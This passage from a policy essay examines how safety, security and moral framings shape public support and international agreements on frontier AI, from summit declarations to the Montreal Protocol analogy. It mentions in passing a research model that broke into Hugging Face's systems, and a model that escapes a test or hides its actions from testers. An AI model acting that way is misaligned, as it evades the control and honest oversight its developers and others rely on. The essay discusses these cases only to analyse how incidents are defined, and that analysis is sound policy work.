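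An experiment could compare these frames in the United States, China, Germany, the United Kingdom, Brazil and India. All participants would read the same facts about the Hugging Face break-in. A control group would read nothing else, and three other groups would each read one more paragraph: a safety one about weak containment, a security one about what criminals or a hostile state could do with the same abilities, or a moral one about who must answer for the harm.

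All participants would then consider the same proposal, a law requiring companies to test their most capable models before release. The researchers would ask whether participants supported it, how important they thought the subject was compared with other national problems, and whether they would accept stricter or weaker versions. Two weeks later, the researchers would repeat the questions with as many participants as possible.

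*Anquan* in Chinese and *Sicherheit* in German can each mean safety or security, so the researchers would describe each danger instead of naming it. Before the main study, a few hundred people in each country would read the paragraphs and say in their own words what each one warned about. If German readers of the security paragraph mentioned accidents as often as attackers, the researchers would rewrite that paragraph.

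The hostile state is harder to translate. It would probably mean China to Americans, the United States to people in China, and Russia to many Germans. Naming China changes the message for readers there, but naming no country loses some of the force that makes the frame attractive to American campaigners. The main study could leave the country unnamed, and a smaller one could test versions that name a local rival.

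The experiment would need far more people per country than the climate megastudy had for each message. Suppose a frame raises support by 0.08 standard deviations in one country and lowers it by 0.08 in another, a difference of 0.16. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, it must be about 2.8 times its standard error. As with differences between parties, the comparison involves four groups, so each group needs

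4 × (2.8 ÷ 0.16)² = 1,225 people

An experiment with four groups in each of six countries would need 29,400 people, about half as many as in the climate megastudy. If the difference between countries were only 0.08, it would need four times as many, or 117,600. The researchers should also announce in advance which countries they will compare. Six countries make 15 pairs, so testing three frames would allow 45 comparisons, any of which could produce a surprising result by chance.

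Such an experiment could distinguish between possibilities that existing surveys can't. If all three paragraphs raised support by similar amounts everywhere, campaigners could share material across borders and stop arguing about which frame to use. If the security paragraph raised support in the United States but lowered it in Germany, an international campaign would need to keep its American advertisements out of Europe, which is hard to do online.

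The Chinese results would need careful interpretation because participants might hesitate to oppose anything that sounded like government policy. This hesitation would raise support in all four groups, so comparing the groups would mostly cancel it out. But the hesitation would distort the comparison if one paragraph sounded more official than the others, as one about hostile states easily might. The researchers could check by asking participants who they thought had written their paragraph.

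## What framing can do for agreement between governments

A government that wants an agreement on frontier AI has to satisfy both foreign governments and the people at home who could block it, and an argument that wins over one group can put off the other. Even an experiment that showed which argument for testing AI models works best on the public in each of six countries would leave their diplomats with this problem.

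### Two audiences

In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game. Negotiators bargain with one another internationally, and each also needs approval at home from a legislature, ministries, companies or voters. Putnam called the range of deals that a government could get approved at home its win-set. Governments can agree only on a deal that falls within all their win-sets.

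Suppose the United States and China are negotiating a treaty on testing frontier models, and they disagree mainly about how closely each side may check the other's tests. The level of checking can range from 0, where each side takes the other's word, to 10, where every large data centre has permanent foreign inspectors. China's leaders would accept any level up to 5. Sixty US senators support the treaty because they fear accidents, and they would accept any level from 3 upwards. If all 100 senators vote, the treaty needs 67 votes, so it is seven short.

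The treaty's American sponsors now argue that it would stop China from secretly building dangerous systems. This wins over ten more senators, but they expect China to cheat, so they insist on a level of at least 8. The treaty now has 70 supporters at level 8, which China would refuse, and still only 60 at level 5. The new argument would look like a success to anyone who counted only how many senators favour a treaty.

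Putnam pointed out that a small win-set can also help in bargaining. A president who can truthfully say that the Senate will reject anything below level 6 may get a concession that a less constrained president wouldn't, or may get no agreement at all.

Governments also hear each other's domestic arguments. A campaign can show different advertisements to conservatives and liberals, but Chinese officials can see both.

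Negotiators can sometimes solve a domestic problem by changing one word. The final draft of the 2015 Paris climate agreement said that rich countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide targets for cutting emissions. A binding target would probably have needed the Senate's approval, which President Obama had no hope of getting. American officials objected, and "shall" became "should" in the last hours of the talks.

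### Agreeing for different reasons

In 1995 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how people who disagree about values can still agree about what to do. He called this an incompletely theorized agreement. Some people want to protect endangered species out of a duty to nature, some because it keeps ecosystems stable, and others because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. They can all vote for the same law as long as they don't have to agree on the reason.

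Sunstein also described people who share an abstract principle, such as free speech, but disagree about what it requires in a particular case. Most summit declarations on AI are closer to this kind of agreement. A government can endorse "trustworthy AI" without knowing what it would have to do.

Incident reporting looks like a good subject for an incompletely theorized agreement, because people can want this specific measure for many reasons. Three countries could all promise to tell each other about serious AI incidents. One wants to learn how systems fail or escape control. Another wants early warning of attacks and thefts. The third thinks that people wronged by AI deserve to see someone held accountable. The table shows which events each country would naturally call an incident.

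| Event | Safety | Security | Morality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals get around a model's safeguards and use it to shut down a hospital | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A model escapes from a test and enters another company's servers | Yes | No | No |
| A model hides what it is doing from its testers, and nobody is hurt | Yes | No | No |
| Foreign spies steal a model | No | Yes | No |
| A chatbot encourages a teenager to kill himself | Yes | No | Yes |
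| A hiring program works as designed and turns away qualified women | No | No | Yes |

If the three countries report only events that they all recognize as incidents, they will report one of the six and omit the one most like the Hugging Face break-in. If they report every event that any of them recognizes, they will report all six, but the security-minded country will have to tell the others that spies have stolen from one of its companies, and every government will have to let the others keep count of its discriminatory software.

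Governments could make more progress if they defined an incident by what happened rather than why. "A model entered a computer system without the owner's permission" covers both the hospital case and the escape from the test. The security-minded country has a good reason to accept this wording, because the victim of an intrusion often can't tell at first who or what is behind it. Until OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own models, nobody could have applied a definition that depended on hostile intent.

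This wording does not help the teenager or the rejected women, so the country with moral reasons gets the least from it and may lose interest. The three countries would also have to decide who receives the reports. A safety regulator would want to publish them so other developers could learn from them, while an intelligence agency would want to classify them. An agreement that leaves out the reasons can therefore postpone the argument about them only until somebody has to draft the details.

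The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron launched in November 2026, refers to "serious cyber and AI control incidents". The phrase puts a security category next to a safety one, and the declaration defines neither. According to the Dutch government's copy, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories see value in aligning how they classify incidents and in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The declaration has no separate category for discrimination or for harm to children.

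UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for something similar two weeks later at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados. He wanted countries to use common terms and learn from serious incidents, according to a Chinese-language report by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he wanted more openness about near misses. Near misses are very useful to engineers, but a government that only wants warning of attacks has little reason to report a model that nearly escaped.

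### What governments have signed

The main international texts since 2023 differ in frame, but they also differ in what they ask for and who could sign them.

| Text | Main frame | Supporters | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Safety, including misuse | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, UK and China | Shared study of the risks |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Moral, as openness, inclusion and ethics | 58 signatories, including China and India but not the US or UK | Broad principles |
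| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | Moral, as fair access and development | Nearly 90 countries and organizations, including the US, UK and China | Voluntary cooperation |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Safety | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission, but not the US, UK or China at its launch | Mandatory testing, and talks about an international institution |
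| Paris Call, November 2026 | Safety and security | Six countries and ten companies at first, without the US or China | Outside evaluation, means of shutting models down, and shared warnings |
| Guterres's proposal, November 2026 | Safety, then peace and security | The proposal of one official | A global framework within a year |

The Bletchley Declaration warned of serious harm from AI, "either deliberate or unintentional", so a government worried about terrorists and one worried about accidents could both sign it. Signing also committed them to little. Rachovitsa, in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, describes the declaration as a political commitment to identify shared risks and build a scientific understanding of them.

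The Paris text that came next shifted the emphasis to "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, according to the Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025). Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary* points out that the text had nothing concrete on AI risks and didn't even mention the international scientific report that the Bletchley summit had commissioned.

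The United States and Britain both refused to sign the Paris AI summit agreement, for nearly opposite reasons. Britain complained that it lacked practical clarity and didn't address national security, while Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against too much regulation (ITPro, *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*). A stronger security section might have satisfied Britain, but probably not the United States if it included rules.

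The table does not establish that safety language united everyone in 2023 or that moral language drove away the United States and Britain in 2025, because both countries changed government between the two summits. The host also changed, and hosts largely decide what a summit is about. Britain, the 2023 host, wanted to discuss dangerous models, while France wanted investment, and Macron announced €109 billion of it. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, speakers on security threats and company safety plans had to present in hotels around Paris.

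India then used its turn as host to speak for poorer countries. At the New Delhi summit, Guterres said the future of AI could not be left to "a handful of countries" or "the whims of a few billionaires" (UN India (2026)). The United States signed the resulting declaration under the same president who had rejected the Paris statement a year earlier, so inclusive language can't have been enough to make it refuse.

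The two Paris texts make a slightly better comparison because Macron hosted both meetings. The frame changed from inclusion in the first to safety and security in the second. Britain refused to sign the 2025 statement but had signed the Paris Call within a day of its launch, as had Japan and Sierra Leone. This fits Britain's earlier complaint, since the new text covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as loss of control.

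China signed in 2025 but wasn't among the first signatories in 2026, and the United States again stayed out, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion (Stanciuc 2026, in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). But much else had changed besides the frame. The 2025 summit was a large public event, while the 2026 meeting had about 50 participants. The Hugging Face break-in happened between them, and signing the new text meant agreeing to more.

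How much a text demands seems to predict American support for it at least as well as its framing does. The current administration accepted a voluntary declaration about access and development but refused one about evaluation and incident reports. In September, Trump had gathered AI executives to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026). If the objection is to outside oversight, replacing the word "safety" wouldn't remove it.

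The Paris Call isn't very demanding either. Developers promise to be able to shut down their models "including during training and internal use", which would cover a research model like the one that broke into Hugging Face. But they promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The text sets no common limit on acceptable risk, and Stanciuc's headline reports a safety group's complaint that it lacks teeth.

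Even the official copies of the declaration differ on whether to list verification, a difficult point, as urgent. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch copy and the host's, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), add verification.

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) is more ambitious. It calls for mandatory testing before release and proposes that UN members explore an institution that could verify compliance and convene states when models pass certain thresholds. Yet it was easy to sign, because it mostly calls for action by companies and the UN. Kenya's president, for example, could endorse mandatory testing without having to impose it on any frontier developer.

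### One proposal in several frames

Guterres has presented much the same idea in all three frames. In July 2026, at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, he put children first, saying any agreement must protect them from manipulation and abuse (Johnson, *From AI to 'killer robots'*). He also wanted common approaches to testing and said that "human rights must be protected" (UN News, 2026). On September 23, he warned rival AI developers against a "race to the bottom on AI safety" (Jamaica Gleaner, *UN chief urges global AI cooperation*, 2026).

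In Bridgetown on November 23, Guterres asked for "a common foundation for AI safety", with shared tests, transparency requirements and independent oversight. He also described AI as the biggest transfer of power in human history, from states to a few companies and people (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). The next day he spoke to the Security Council about AI on the battlefield and in nuclear command systems, then asked for the same kind of framework (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

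Talking about war to the Security Council, and about inequality to a summit largely for poorer countries, is sensible, but nobody can tell yet whether it worked. Governments were already paying far more attention to AI. At the UN's annual high-level week, 135 leaders raised concerns about it in 2026, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, so a successor will have to meet the one-year deadline and may prefer another frame.

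### Safety between rivals

Framing a risk as a matter of safety can help diplomacy because enemies can share a danger. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives an example from the Cold War. In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorized detonation of nuclear weapons. Americans would have been among the victims of a Soviet accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

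With AI, it can be harder to share a safety method without also improving a rival's products. Bucknall and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It was meant to make models safer, but it also made them more useful. A government that thinks it is ahead may therefore see a joint safety project as helping its rival catch up.

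Countries that buy AI see a shared danger differently from countries that build it. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, was asked whether her country should be able to cut off a foreign company's models in an emergency, and she said that this "has to be a condition of the sale". For Mottley, a kill switch is partly about sovereignty. Poorer countries at the summit also wanted access to computing power, so a safety agreement that offered them only restrictions would probably have trouble winning their support.

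Even the word "safety" can be an obstacle. After Britain and the United States removed it from the names of their own institutes, they proposed renaming the international network of institutes too. Rachovitsa recounts that the other members refused at first. The network has since become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes what the members do but not why, which probably fits Sunstein's account of how people can agree on a practice without agreeing on the reasons for it. The change may not have been enough to keep all the members working together, since the United States had already skipped two of the network's joint testing exercises.

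### Security and the partner who is also the threat

A security frame can bring in defence and intelligence agencies, which have the money, secret information and direct access to heads of government to get things done. But framing AI as a race presents China to the public as the danger, and an agreement to control frontier AI would achieve little without China. In Putnam's terms, the race framing leaves both sides with fewer concessions they can defend at home.

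Rivals can still cooperate for security reasons. Bucknall and colleagues mention the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory so that none would mistake an exercise for an attack, and Chinese and American agreements to combat money laundering through cryptocurrency. These agreements address dangers that all parties want to reduce, such as crime or accidental war. The version of the AI security frame that focuses on misuse by terrorists could work the same way.

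Governments can find it hardest to work together on subjects where they have an obvious common enemy. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon requires experts who know a good deal about making one, and neither government wants to show the other what its experts know. Two countries may therefore agree that bioterrorism is the best reason to cooperate but find it safer to cooperate on something else.

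In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A person could support this to prevent a malfunction, to keep a crisis stable or because it is wrong to let a machine decide whether millions of people die, so the two presidents didn't need a common reason. They also didn't need to define an incident or accept inspections, which helps to explain why they could agree so easily and why outsiders can't check whether either country has kept its word.

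### Morality and its different traditions

Moral language has the widest reach in principle. A claim about human dignity applies to everyone, and a document such as *Magnifica Humanitas* has readers in almost every country. But governments can mean different things when they say they protect people. A European minister may mean freedom from state surveillance, a Chinese official may mean social order and development, and a Caribbean prime minister may mean a fair share of the world's computer chips.

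The first international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, has a moral frame. The United States and Britain signed it in September 2024, but China hasn't joined. The negotiators came mostly from countries that already shared a tradition of human rights law, and they let governments exempt activities that protect national security. So a moral frame can produce binding law among countries with similar values. But other countries had a greater need for a common text on frontier AI, and much of what worries them falls under the national security exemption.

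Individuals from very different traditions have found it easier to agree than governments have. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026, lists engineered pandemics, manipulation of children, threats to national security and violations of human rights in a single sentence. Its individual signatories include Jie Tang, founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, and Malo Bourgon, who runs an American institute that warns of human extinction. But the signatories didn't have to agree on exactly where the lines should be or get a treaty ratified.

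A moral frame may also have helped to attract companies. In December 2026 Google and Nvidia signed the Dumfries House Principles, which promise a "human-centred approach" to AI (LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). Neither was among the first signatories of the Paris Call a month earlier. However, the principles grew out of a meeting with King Charles III, and executives might find it harder to refuse a king's invitation than a president's declaration. The companies may also have thought the principles would require less of them.

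### What rivals could do together

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which countries acknowledge a shared view and pursue it separately, from collaboration, in which they do something together. A summit declaration is usually coordination, while a joint test of a model is collaboration. Framing probably matters more for coordination, because most of what the governments produce is words, while collaboration can fail for more practical reasons.

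The researchers looked for three kinds of harm. Joint work could make AI more capable, either in general or mainly in the rival country. It could expose secrets, or give someone an opportunity to do damage, for instance by hiding a back door in software that both countries use. The researchers compared four areas of technical safety research and concluded that two might be especially suitable: methods for verifying what other developers are doing, and shared protocols.

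Verification research is attractive because both sides need to trust the result. If American engineers alone designed a device to check how a data centre uses its chips, Chinese officials would reasonably wonder what else it recorded. The United States and the Soviet Union addressed a similar problem in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. In the imaginary treaty, China's leaders might accept checks at level 8 if the method revealed less about Chinese models, and that would produce an agreement without changing any American senator's mind.

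Scientists in the United States and China don't seem to need much persuading to work together. They write more papers with each other than researchers from any other two countries do, and since 2017 more foreign co-authors of American AI safety papers have come from China than from anywhere else. Most American AI safety papers still have no foreign co-author, and the two governments have cooperated far less than their scientists.

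### Ozone and climate

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the usual example of a successful treaty on a global danger. It restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, and every country eventually joined. Its supporters had a very good frame, because people could picture a hole in the sky. Thinner ozone also meant more skin cancer, which voters already feared and President Reagan had had himself. The US Senate approved the treaty by 83 votes to 0.

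Ten years later the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 exempted developing countries from cuts, and the United States never ratified it. Sunstein compared the two treaties in a 2007 article. He used an estimate by the US Environmental Protection Agency for ozone and one by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer for climate.

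| What the United States would do | Benefits to the US | Costs to the US | Benefits per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the Montreal Protocol | $3,575 billion | $21 billion | $170 |
| Make the same CFC cuts alone | $1,363 billion | $21 billion | $65 |
| Join the Kyoto Protocol | $12 billion | $325 billion | 4 cents |

On these figures, Americans would have gained a great deal from cutting CFCs even if nobody else did, so they didn't need to trust the Soviet Union or feel any duty to the planet. The Kyoto estimate is more doubtful, and many economists now put the damage from climate change much higher. But senators in 1997 voted on what they believed then, and many feared for jobs in coal, cars and steel.

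Costs and frames aren't completely separate. Most of the estimated benefit of protecting ozone came from avoiding deaths from skin cancer, and somebody first had to present spray cans as a health problem. But Europeans heard the same warnings about cancer. Britain and France had large CFC producers of their own, and their governments resisted deep cuts for longer than the American government did. If the frame had been decisive, all three governments should have reacted in much the same way.

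Substitutes mattered too. In 1986 DuPont, the largest American producer of CFCs, said it could develop alternatives within about five years if regulation made them worth selling. No single product could replace coal, oil and gas. Money helped bring poorer countries into the Montreal Protocol, which China and India joined only after rich countries agreed in 1990 to pay for their transition. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out.

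Checking compliance was easier as well. Few companies made CFCs, and scientists could measure the gases in the air regardless of what governments reported. In 2018 scientists announced that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. A year later they traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

The 2015 Paris Agreement let each country choose its own climate target, so governments could join for the sake of clean air, energy security, new industries or future generations. Nearly all of them joined, without having to agree on why. But a government can also leave for its own reasons. The United States left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in 2026.

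Frontier AI resembles CFCs in some ways and fossil fuels in others. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and so many of them are American that the United States would get much of the benefit of a testing law even if it acted alone. Framing AI as a race tends to hide this benefit by drawing attention only to what a country loses by going first. But no substitute exists for the most capable model, and a secret training run leaves nothing in the air for foreign scientists to measure.

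Negotiators could copy some of the Montreal Protocol's methods. Macron has argued that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles to get access to markets, which resembles the Protocol's restrictions on trading CFCs with countries outside the treaty. Guterres's proposed fund for building AI capacity in poorer countries could do part of what the ozone fund did for China and India, if countries had to join the agreement to receive the money.

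The Montreal Protocol also took effect only after countries responsible for at least two thirds of the world's CFC consumption had ratified it. A treaty on frontier AI could set a similar threshold based on computing power. It would then almost certainly need US ratification to take effect, even if every other government that signed in New Delhi had ratified it.
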